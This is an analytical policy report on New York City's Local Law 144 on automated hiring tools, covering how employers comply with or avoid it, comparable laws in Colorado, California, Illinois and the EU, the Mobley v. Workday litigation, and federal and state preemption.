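Cities had already banned one kind of pricing algorithm. Landlords use software from RealPage and similar companies to set rents. The software drew on competing landlords' private data, such as actual rents and vacancies, to recommend a rent for each apartment. Critics argued that this let landlords raise rents together without meeting. RealPage denied that its software was unlawful.

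San Francisco passed the first city ban on rent-setting software in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Berkeley followed within about a year. In October 2025, New York State banned landlords from using such software to collude on rents, according to PYMNTS's *NY Becomes First State to Implement Law Regulating Algorithmic Pricing by Retailers* (2025).

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025 and New York State that November, arguing in both cases that its recommendations to landlords are speech and that the bans violate the First Amendment. A ban on personalized pricing is probably easier to defend against this argument, because RealPage gives advice that a landlord can ignore, while a store that shows a shopper a price is making an offer to sell. But a company that supplies pricing software to stores could make the same claim as RealPage. Defending such a suit is also a heavier burden for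 a city like Berkeley, with about 120,000 people, than for New York State.

The effect of these bans on rents is hard to isolate. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. A fully effective ban might save tenants that much, but the estimate does not measure savings from any city's ban. A landlord can also comply by switching to software that uses only public data, and may still charge a similar rent.

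A national settlement also makes the comparison harder. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least a year old. These terms apply across the country, so rents in cities without a ban no longer show what would have happened under the old software. San Francisco's rents rose quickly in 2025 as AI companies expanded there, but they might have risen faster without the ban.

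It is too early to judge how the pricing bans in Seattle and New York will affect prices. Researchers can avoid part of the problem with the rent bans by measuring prices now, before companies adjust. They could repeat the Instacart test on several shopping apps in New York and in a city without a ban, then run it again a year after New York's ban takes effect. The test would need to record prices after discounts, or a store that had switched from personalized prices to personalized coupons would appear to have stopped charging customers different amounts.

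## Whether employers change, drop or move their hiring tools

The council wanted Local Law 144 to make hiring tools fairer. But an employer can also respond by dropping its tool, describing it differently or not using it for New York jobs, much as San Francisco's police asked other departments to run searches that their own city had banned. Lawyers, auditors and employers have described most of these responses, but no published study appears to measure how common any of them is.

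### Five responses and the traces they leave

Suppose a bank uses software to rank applicants in New York and Chicago. It can comply with the law by publishing an audit, or go further and improve the software. It can stop using the software in both cities. It can keep using it but claim that a person decides, or it can exclude its New York jobs. Each response would leave different evidence:

| Response | Published audits | Job advertisements | Vendor's sales and usage records | Hiring outcomes |
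|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | A new audit each year | A notice in the ad or on the careers page | Scoring continues | No change expected |
| Improve the tool | Ratios rise from year to year | The same notice | A new model or cutoff | Gaps between groups narrow |
| Stop using it | None, or the audits end | No notice | Scoring stops in both cities | Depends on how recruiters choose |
| Claim that a person decides | None | A statement about human review, or nothing | Scoring continues | Little change |
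| Exclude New York | None | Jobs move away, or nothing changes if the bank only turns off scoring | Scoring stops in New York only | Change in New York only |

The last three responses leave applicants with no audit to read, so public documents can rarely show which one an employer chose. The vendor's records could, because they show where the software is still scoring people. Improvement is also hard to confirm from audits alone, because a lower cutoff or a larger pool of employers can raise the impact ratios without any change to the software.

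### Which jobs and applicants the law covers

The audit requirement depends on where the job is, while the notice requirement also depends on where the applicant lives. Under the June 2023 guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer's tool needs an audit if the job is at a New York City office at least part time, or if the job is fully remote but associated with an office there. If the bank uses an AEDT, its duties are:

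| Applicant lives in | Job | Audit required? | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | Manhattan office, one day a week | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio | Fully remote, associated with the Manhattan office | Yes | No |
| Brooklyn | Newark office, in New Jersey | No | No |
| Brooklyn | Fully remote, associated with the Newark office | No | No |

The bank could not avoid the audit by turning away applicants who live in the city, but it might by assigning a remote job to Newark. DCWP did not explain how employers should decide which office a remote job is associated with, according to Mondaq's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law*, which reprints a note by the law firm Cooley.

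The guidance treats employment agencies differently because the law covers an agency if it is itself located in the city. The law firm Mintz asks in *NYC Releases Automated Employment Decision Tools FAQs* (2023) whether a New York agency must therefore comply even when it fills jobs entirely elsewhere. Read literally, the guidance requires an audit in that case, but requires notice only to candidates who live in the city.

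### Keeping the tool and saying that a person decides

The best-documented response is employers deciding that the law does not cover their tools. Paul White, who audits companies' hiring at the firm Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients set their audits aside after DCWP issued its final rules in April 2023. The clients said the law did not apply because their recruiters had enough influence over decisions. White's account links the employers' choice to the law, whereas a missing audit alone does not show why an employer has none. But he gave no exact number, and his clients may not be typical.

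Vendors give employers grounds to argue that the law does not cover their tools. ADP, which sells payroll and recruiting software, offers a tool that rates an applicant's match with a job from "low" to "excellent". ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ’s* (2026) states that the company does not intend employers to rely solely on the rating, weigh it more than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. DCWP's three tests for coverage describe these uses in almost the same words. ADP concludes that the tool is not an AEDT if employers use it as intended, but ADP does not control how they use it. HiredScore, another vendor, writes that its grades of A to D do not "supplant human judgment".

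ADP also points out that its software has no cutoff, so recruiters can see every application. But Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos Law, told Fleischer-Black that recruiters often do not review all the lowest-ranked applications. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine said that if a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to read, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the others. On that reading, the law would apply to many employers who say that a person decides.

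Some vendors that deny the law covers their tools still publish test results. ADP tested its tool on more than 48,000 résumés and reported impact ratios of at least 0.948, with independent testing to follow a pilot. These ratios offer limited reassurance because more than 80 percent of every group in the results passed, which means no ratio could fall below 0.8.

### Giving up the tool

There is less evidence that employers stopped using AI, and it comes mainly from Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said people had told him that one result of the law was "foregoing use of AI processes" that they had used before. His account makes it likely that some employers dropped their tools, but he did not name them or say how many there were.

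The article also quotes Josh Zywien of Paradox.ai, a company that automates parts of recruiting. He said many clients had raised concerns after the law took effect, and he worried that companies might eventually refuse to use AI at all. His worry is a vendor's prediction about the market and does not show that any customers left.

At the time, the city had received no complaints about the law and taken no enforcement action, so employers who dropped their tools were probably not reacting to fines. They may have been more concerned about what an audit would reveal to people who might sue them. In January 2026, after the state comptroller's critical audit, DLA Piper told employers they might face more frequent investigations and higher penalties. Stricter enforcement would make using an unaudited tool riskier, but employers can reduce that risk by either auditing the tool or dropping it.

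### Keeping the tool away from New York

One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers in writing that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. This first-hand statement is stronger evidence than a lawyer's account of unnamed clients, but it comes from only one of the 26 companies that completed the survey.

Kumarasamy told Fleischer-Black that other companies had discussed internally whether to stop using AI tools in New York, but he did not know whether they had done so. Keith Ybanez, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, thought the city was too important economically for many employers to leave out. James Sherer of BakerHostetler warned that because New York's applicants are unusually diverse, a company that removes them from its data might do worse in an audit if another jurisdiction later requires one.

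Turning off a tool for one city can be easy. Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, lets customers choose which offices' jobs receive AI match scores. An employer that wants to avoid the audit can exclude its New York office from the scoring and keep hiring there.

Employers can turn off the scores, so it is unlikely that many would move the jobs themselves. Moving a job means finding workers somewhere else, perhaps at another office, while turning off the scores only gives recruiters more to read. Remote jobs might be an exception, because an employer can assign them to another office on paper. None of these accounts describes an employer that moved a job out of the city because of Local Law 144.

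### How one audit can affect hiring elsewhere

The law could also change hiring outside New York, because vendors sell the same software across the country. Suppose a vendor has 500 customers, 50 of which hire in New York. Those 50 ask for an audit, which shows that the model gives low scores to women who have taken career breaks. If the vendor corrects the model for all its customers, applicants to the other 450 companies benefit too, although New York cannot regulate those companies.

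DCWP's rules make this easier because several employers can share an audit, and the data do not have to come from New York. Fleischer-Black reported that NBCUniversal posted a shared audit covering 4.1 million applications to many employers. A pool that large almost certainly included many jobs outside the city. EBG's *Automated Employment Decision Tool (AEDT) Notice* (2025) covers only New York City positions, but it links to an audit of software from the vendor SmartRecruiters, which is not specific to the city.

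Companies also publish some information that the law does not require. Eightfold, which sells a model that scores applicants from 0 to 5, publishes an explanation of the model whether or not Local Law 144 applies, so a job seeker in Chicago can also read it.

It is less clear that the law has led vendors to improve their models. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino write that their audit software can turn the cost of compliance into a way to reduce errors and improve accuracy. Their company sells the software, and they describe what it can do rather than a measured effect of the law. Even so, vendors can only fix problems they know about, and an audit may reveal some.

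Shared audits can also remove the pressure to improve a hiring tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for not distinguishing between impact ratios for all positions combined and those for a single position. A vendor whose combined ratio is 0.95 has little reason to check whether women do badly in one kind of job. The paper recommends measuring each position separately, as existing employment standards do.

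### What happened after Colorado's pay law

Colorado is a better-measured case of employers avoiding a local hiring rule. Since January 2021, the state has required employers with any staff in Colorado to include pay in their job postings. Some companies responded by advertising remote jobs open to anyone except Coloradans. A volunteer website had listed 98 such companies and 193 jobs by June 24, 2021, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper.

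The list proved that exclusion happened, but not that it was common. National Law Review (2021) reported that state officials examined more than 200 remote postings and found that 99 percent did not exclude Coloradans. The other 1 percent is only about two postings, so the true share of postings that excluded Coloradans could easily have been 2 or 3 percent, but it is unlikely to have been 20 percent.

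The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment then told employers, in its *Notice Regarding Labor Law Compliance* (2021), that any employer with Colorado staff had to state the pay in postings for every remote job, even if it refused to hire Coloradans. The department had found dozens of employers that got this wrong. Only jobs that had to be done at a site outside Colorado were exempt.

*The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) measured the law's wider effects by comparing Colorado with other states before and after January 2021. The share of Colorado postings that included pay rose from about 35 percent to nearly 70 percent within a year. The researchers found no fall in employment or in the number of postings. Before the law, the average employer posted 0.4 ads a month for a given occupation in a given county, and the estimates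 rule out a drop of more than 0.025 ads, or about 6 percent.

HR Dive reported a less favorable result from the research hub Recruitonomics, which found that postings on the job site Indeed fell 8.2 percent more in Colorado than in Utah. Recruitonomics acknowledged its study's limits. With only one comparison state, anything that helped Utah's job market would look like harm from Colorado's law. Arnold and colleagues used many states and followed the same employers' ads for the same occupations, so their finding deserves more weight. But they counted only jobs located in Colorado, so they could have missed remote jobs that out-of-state companies closed to Coloradans.

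The comparison suggests that a few well-publicized cases of avoidance can occur without any detectable loss of jobs. It does not show that the same is true of Local Law 144, for several reasons:

- Anyone can see that an ad lacks a salary. By October 2024, Colorado had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000 in fines, although it has fewer people than New York City. Applicants in New York usually cannot see whether software ranked them.
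- A Colorado employer can comply by adding a pay range and a few words about benefits. A New York employer needs an audit, which costs money and may help someone sue it.
- An employer cannot avoid Colorado's law while advertising a job there, except by breaking it. In New York it can turn off the software or give the score less weight, so it has less reason to move the job.

The Colorado study therefore gives some reassurance about jobs leaving New York, but says little about whether employers are dropping their tools.

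### How to measure the law's effect in New York

A researcher could adapt the Colorado method by comparing the same firms' vacancies in New York and elsewhere, before and after enforcement began in July 2023:

*Effect = (New York after − New York before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)*

Suppose that before enforcement, a group of firms used software to score applicants for 80 percent of their vacancies in New York and 80 percent elsewhere. Afterward, they used it for 50 percent of vacancies in New York and 75 percent elsewhere. The share fell by 30 percentage points in New York and 5 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is a drop of 25 points.

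The same calculation could detect relocation if it used the number of vacancies, or a change in outcomes if it used the share of women among the people interviewed. Researchers could study relocation with databases of job postings alone. They would need vendors' records of which vacancies received scores to study the tools, and employers' hiring records to study outcomes. They should also compare the same occupations, since New York has an unusual mix of jobs.

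The law was originally due to apply in January 2023, and some employers prepared early. Fleischer-Black found that Bloomberg, The Hartford and Frito-Lay had audited data from 2022, apparently because of the original date. If a firm had already dropped its tool by the spring of 2023, a comparison that starts in July would miss the change. Month-by-month estimates beginning before the council passed the bill in 2021 would help detect early changes, though the pandemic was still disrupting hiring then.

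Another problem is that a change in job ads might have come instead from New York City's own pay transparency law, which took effect in November 2022. Similar laws took effect in California and Washington State in January 2023, so the same firms' offices there are a better comparison than offices in states without a pay law.

The hardest problem is that a firm may respond to Local Law 144 by changing its tools everywhere. If the firms in the example had reduced scoring from 80 to 50 percent in both places for this reason, the estimated effect would be zero. Researchers could also compare these firms with ones that have never hired in New York, but those firms may use a vendor's product that changed because of the law.

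The effect may also be too small to detect. If 5 percent of firms cut their New York vacancies by a tenth, and these firms were of average size, total vacancies would fall by only 0.5 percent. Even with more than 14 million postings, Arnold and colleagues could rule out only drops of more than about 6 percent. A study of New York should therefore focus on firms that were using scoring software before 2021. Vendors' records could identify these firms.

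### Whether applicants gain when employers drop a tool

Abandoning a biased tool can help applicants. A single model can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it, so an applicant it underrates may lose many jobs for one reason. Recruiters are biased too, but they do not all make the same mistakes. Employers with the worst audit results may also be the most likely to drop their tools, to hide those results, in which case the law would be removing the most biased tools. This is plausible, but no one has published the evidence to test it.

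One argument against dropping the tools is that employers would then rely on human judgment, which can also be biased. Schulman told Columbia News Service that some clients had hoped AI would lead them to candidates they would not otherwise have contacted. He said private equity firms and investment banks have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth, in communities without a strong record of diversity. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, thinks the law is toothless but does not want a return to purely human hiring because, she argues, people have underestimated women, people of color and people with disabilities for decades.

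*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites two earlier studies as evidence that algorithms may improve the quality of hiring decisions. However, better hires for the employer do not necessarily mean fairer treatment of applicants, and good results from one algorithm do not show that the products sold in New York work well.

An employer that drops its own tool may not return to purely human hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* notes that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend, so software can influence which applicants a company notices even if the company never chose to use it.

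Whether applicants gain when an employer drops a hiring tool depends on the tool and on what replaces it. Suppose that with the software, 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.8. If recruiters working alone interview 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio falls to 0.7 and women are worse off. If they interview 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women, the ratio rises to 0.9 and women are better off.

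Many employers could make this comparison from their own records. White told Fleischer-Black that fair employment laws have long required companies to collect data on hiring choices, and that companies need to check for bias whether or not they use AI. Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish such figures only if it uses an AEDT. If the city required the same figures for human screening, an employer could no longer avoid publishing them by dropping its tool or saying that a person decides.

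## How states and national governments copy, replace or override city rules

An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by switching off its software for one office. A state or national rule is harder to avoid because it covers more of the employer's jobs, and it can also put duties on the companies that make the software. Illinois, Colorado, California and the European Union have written rules that apply to hiring software, but none requires a yearly independent bias audit with a public summary, which is the core of Local Law 144.

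### Hiring rules in December 2026

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Can individuals sue? | Penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use an AEDT | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice | DCWP | No new right | Up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 per violation | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers that use AI in hiring and other job decisions | No discriminatory effect; notice of the AI | State human rights agencies | Yes, after filing a charge | Damages and orders such as back pay | January 1, 2026 |
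| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and users of tools that materially influence important decisions | Notice; after a rejection, an explanation, data correction and human review | Attorney general | No new right | Up to $20,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| California, civil rights rules | Employers with at least five employees | No discriminatory tools; keep records for four years | Civil Rights Department | Yes, after filing a complaint | Damages and orders such as back pay | October 1, 2025 |
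| California, privacy rules | Larger businesses whose tools replace human decisions | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general | No | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, adjusted for inflation | January 1, 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Makers and users of recruitment software | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, notice to applicants | National authorities | The Act gives a right to complain, not to damages | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2, 2027 |

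The EU's duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them, to as late as August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using most software that infers workers' emotions.

Colorado's January 1 start date is not certain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over the state's earlier AI law. In November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated January 1 as the deadline for companies to comply. Once enforcement begins, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing. This requirement lasts until 2030, according to the Colorado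 General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary.

### The same résumé ranker under other laws

In the earlier example, three employers used the same résumé ranker and each rejected an applicant because of its score, but New York's law required an audit only from the employer that gave the score the most weight.

Colorado's law would probably cover all three. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. At each employer, a higher score would have gotten the applicant an interview. Connecticut passed a similar test in May 2026, which covers a tool that is a "substantial factor", meaning one that "meaningfully alters" the result (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

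Illinois prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, regardless of how much weight the AI's output carries. The EU classifies recruitment software by its purpose and exempts tools that do only minor tasks. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, which almost certainly include software that scores applicants from their résumés.

California's privacy rules are narrower than New York's in one way, because they apply only if a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer could therefore give a score more weight than anything else and still fall outside these rules, if a recruiter reviews each case in this way. The rules also make an exception for some hiring tools that work as intended without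 unlawful discrimination. The state's civil rights rules, which do not depend on whether a person is involved, matter more to most applicants.

Vendors and civil society groups in New York argued over how much weight a tool's output must carry to "substantially assist" a decision, and the same dispute has already reappeared in Colorado. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. An agency can still narrow a statute's broad definition when it writes the detailed rules.

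A rejected applicant in Denver will learn more about her own case than one in Manhattan. The employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how she can exercise her rights. She can ask how to correct false information, such as a missing degree, but she cannot correct the score itself. She can also request human review. A similar explanation would help the woman in Queens whose résumé a bank's software ranked 200th, because she would learn about the software after the decision even if she had missed an earlier notice.

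But the Denver applicant will not get statistics on how the tool treats women or Black applicants, so she could learn that a score counted against her without finding out whether the tool regularly gave people like her low scores. New York's audits can provide some evidence about this, if the employer publishes one.

Colorado also regulates software developers. According to Colorado House Democrats, developers must describe a tool's training data and known limitations to their customers and give them instructions for human review. Under Local Law 144, an employer is responsible for an audit but may have no right to this information from its vendor.

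### What later lawmakers took from New York

The clearest textual evidence of copying comes from New Jersey. A4909, a bill introduced there in December 2022, would have allowed the sale of an automated employment decision tool only if the tool had a bias audit from the previous year, the sale included a free annual audit service, and the seller gave notice that the law applied. New York's first draft in 2020 contained the same three conditions in nearly the same words.

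New Jersey lawmakers copied the version of the bill that New York City had abandoned after civil rights groups objected to audits before sale. New Jersey's bill did not pass before the legislative session ended.

The other laws have different origins. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before New York's council passed Local Law 144, so it cannot have copied that law. Illinois began regulating AI analysis of video interviews in 2020, also before New York acted. Its newer law adds AI to an existing ban on employment discrimination instead of requiring an audit.

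Colorado's 2026 law replaced one the state passed in 2024, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both. The 2024 law, which drew heavily on a Connecticut bill, required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses criticized these duties as too broad, and that the new law relies instead on disclosure and consumer rights.

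These histories offer little support for the idea that cities are laboratories whose results guide other governments. That would require lawmakers to know how a city's experiment turned out and to change their own bills because of it. Evidence was available to them, since *Null Compliance* appeared in January 2024, before Illinois passed its law that year, and the state comptroller's critical audit appeared five months before Colorado and Connecticut passed theirs.

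The broad definitions in Colorado and Connecticut avoid New York's best-known weakness, but this does not show that lawmakers wrote them in response to New York's experience. Colorado's 2024 law already covered tools that assisted in a decision and could change its outcome, and it was modeled mainly on Connecticut's bill. No hearing record or sponsor's statement links the wording of the Illinois, Colorado, California or EU rules to a documented failure of Local Law 144.

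Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so lawmakers revised it based on predictions about its cost rather than on its results. Those predictions may have been right, but nobody could compare them with what companies spent or what happened to applicants.

New York's law was also hard to learn from, because researchers could not tell whether it covered few employers or many employers ignored it. Legislators could cite the small number of published audits as a reason to reject audit requirements, or blame the law's definition for that number and argue for stronger requirements.

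### Suing the company that makes the software

Private lawsuits are another route to accountability, and they don't depend on a city agency. The most important is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections, including his own, allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

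Mobley needs evidence about groups, because one hundred rejections do not prove bias. If each application had a 2 percent chance of success, about 13 percent of people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. His main theory is disparate impact, which requires a significant difference in outcomes between groups and a link between that difference and Workday's tools. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

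Workday did not employ Mobley or decide whether to hire him, so he first had to show that he could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a vendor can be liable this way when an employer gives it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates.

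*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes the spreadsheet example Lin used to show where this liability ends. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. If an employer chooses the criteria itself, the employer is responsible.

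In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants over 40 could choose to join. One tool at issue, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool makes no recommendations. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument at this early stage, reasoning that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The court also held that applicants could use common evidence to test the software for bias even if employers gave its recommendations different weight.

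An employer can avoid New York's audit by giving the score less weight, but that did not stop applicants from suing the vendor together.

The case also covers types of discrimination that the city's audits do not test for. The age discrimination claim against Workday is the furthest along. In June 2026, Lin also allowed a disability claim to proceed, which alleges that the software may reject people because of indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

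The same ruling let applicants outside California use California's discrimination law for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. New York cannot bind vendors based elsewhere, but under this reasoning, a vendor's home state could protect applicants across the country.

Workday denies discriminating. It argues that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

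### What a lawsuit can uncover

Applicants who sue can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, to ask for records that Local Law 144 never requires employers to publish. Strydom reports that in July 2025 the court told the parties to agree on when Workday would produce a list of customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Researchers studying New York's law have never had a list like that.

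Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's claim in the latest filings that 112 of the employers in the applicants' statements had enabled one of the disputed features, while nearly 500 had not. On those figures, fewer than a fifth had enabled one. The employers are not a random sample, because they were included only if these applicants applied to them. But nobody could have produced even this rough count from public bias audits.

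Workday argues that the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that had switched on the tools and employers that had not. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because most applications fail with or without AI. Testimony cited by the applicants suggests that Workday's customers made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. A useful comparison would examine whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the tools were on. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyze age, which is a serious problem for the age claim.

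Discovery has also failed to produce some of the best evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

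The ruling protected the lawyers' choices but not all of the records behind them. Workday had to produce historical data used in its bias audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The magistrate judge also ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

The applicants cannot get employers' records from Workday either. The court found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, and in July 2026 it found that Workday does not possess the data, although it stores them on its servers. The applicants have had to subpoena individual employers instead, and some of those employers told them to ask Workday.

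The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to keep their most revealing tests private. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an article for defense lawyers, advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for regulators. It warns that audits under rules such as Local Law 144 are harder to keep privileged because they serve a business or regulatory purpose. A vendor could follow this advice by giving regulators only the required impact ratios while its lawyers study the tool's real cutoffs in confidence.

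A public audit requirement is still useful when people can sue, because it makes employers publish results they might otherwise hide. A lawsuit can then test whether the published figures used the right applicants and data.

The case is undecided. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and opposed a broader class action. It argued there was no evidence its AI had scored the great majority of those who joined. Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley sued. If she sides with Workday, many applicants may give up, since few people can afford to sue a large software company alone over a job they might not have gotten anyway.

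Such lawsuits are also rare. Claims Journal notes that many applicants do not know that employers used AI, which also limits complaints to DCWP. A newer California case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, addresses this problem. According to Mills, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold profiled and scored applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. If that theory succeeds, applicants could gain a right to see their scores under a law that long predates AI hiring tools.

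### Which preemption efforts reach cities

States have the most direct power to stop cities from copying New York. California's employment discrimination statute declares that the state intends to occupy the field, which leaves its cities little room for their own discrimination laws. Los Angeles might argue that a duty to publish an audit concerns disclosure rather than discrimination, but an employer would have strong grounds to sue.

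Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. It prohibits AI intended to discriminate, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Because the act overrides local rules, Austin cannot use a law like New York City's to address disparate impacts where intent is not shown. New York State has no comparable ban on local hiring rules, although its legislature could pass one.

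The federal government has so far applied pressure without overriding city laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify ones it considered onerous. In the order, he also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and criticized Colorado's first AI law by name.

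The order does not cancel any state or city law. To do that, a president needs an act of Congress or some other valid federal law, or must persuade a court. The task force could try to sue New York City, because the constitutional limits on state laws, such as the rule against unduly burdening trade between states, also apply to local laws. The threat to broadband money is less useful against a city because those grants go to states.

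The order calls for a proposal for a national law, but the proposal should not override states' rules on the AI they buy and use themselves. If Congress extended this exception to local governments, New York could keep its inventory and new testing office even if it lost Local Law 144.

Congress could override the hiring law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred any "State or political subdivision" from enforcing most rules on AI and automated decision systems. Cities are political subdivisions, so the moratorium would probably have stopped DCWP from enforcing Local Law 144, but the Senate struck it that July. A House bill from September 2025, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, proposed a shorter pause. In late November 2026, Mills reported that there was still no federal AI hiring law.

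Federal policy on disparate impact also affects cities. Under an executive order of April 2025, agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year earlier, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a court brief supporting Mobley, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes. Local Law 144 remains in force, and workers can still bring such claims themselves. But a bad audit is now less likely to attract a federal investigation, so employers have less reason to hide poor results or to correct them.

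The xAI lawsuit concerns Colorado's law, so a ruling would not cancel New York City's. But if a court accepted a broad constitutional argument against rules on algorithmic discrimination, companies could use the same argument against a city.

European cities have less freedom to regulate private AI, because the AI Act sets common rules for the European market. The act makes an exception for laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. National governments may pass such laws, but whether a city can depends on the powers its country gives it.

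### The case for national rules

A company that hires in New York, Denver and Los Angeles may have to notify applicants about the same software in three ways. New York requires notice ten business days before use. California's privacy rules require notice by the time a business collects the applicant's data. Colorado requires a short notice before use and a longer explanation after a rejection. The company also has to apply three definitions of when a tool matters enough for the law to cover it.

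These differences raise employers' costs more than they create conflicts between the laws. An employer can send an early notice, publish an audit and explain rejections without breaking any of the three laws. But the legal work costs about the same whether the employer hires ten people or ten thousand. If it costs $10,000, that is $1,000 per hire for the small employer and $1 for the large one. Colorado's law has no exemption based on size, although an employer with few hires is less likely to use screening software.

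Nobody has a good estimate of the cost. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The criticism is reasonable, but the lack of analysis also weakens claims that the rules are too expensive. Fitting the rules better with existing state and federal systems, as the Chamber requests, would remove some duplication without removing the duties.

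Expertise is a better reason to regulate nationally. Vendors sell the same software across the country, so one national agency with engineers and the power to demand data could test a model once on behalf of every employer that uses it. New York's DCWP has admitted it is not an expert in AI. Even New York would struggle to examine dozens of vendors, and most cities are much smaller.

A single regulator can also stop enforcing the rules everywhere at once. The federal retreat on disparate impact shows how quickly national priorities can change. If Congress had already overridden state and city rules, applicants would have had fewer other agencies to turn to.

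### The case for local rules

New York City began enforcing its law in July 2023, less than two years after the council passed it. The EU proposed its AI Act before that vote, but the Act's hiring duties will not apply until December 2027. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Cities can therefore act sooner than larger governments, although New York City's law produced few published audits and little enforcement.

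The argument that cities should regulate AI because they are close to residents is stronger for a city's own systems than for hiring software. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could question city staff about Smart Check, and Oakland's residents can attend a public hearing on surveillance cameras. Living near City Hall does not help a job applicant see a score on a recruiter's screen, and hiring software often comes from a vendor in another state.

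The value of experiments depends on what governments record. Other lawmakers could have learned much more from New York's law if employers had filed every audit with DCWP, along with the date they began using the tool and the number of applicants it scored. Colorado could do better by counting how many applicants request human review and how often the reviewer changes the decision.

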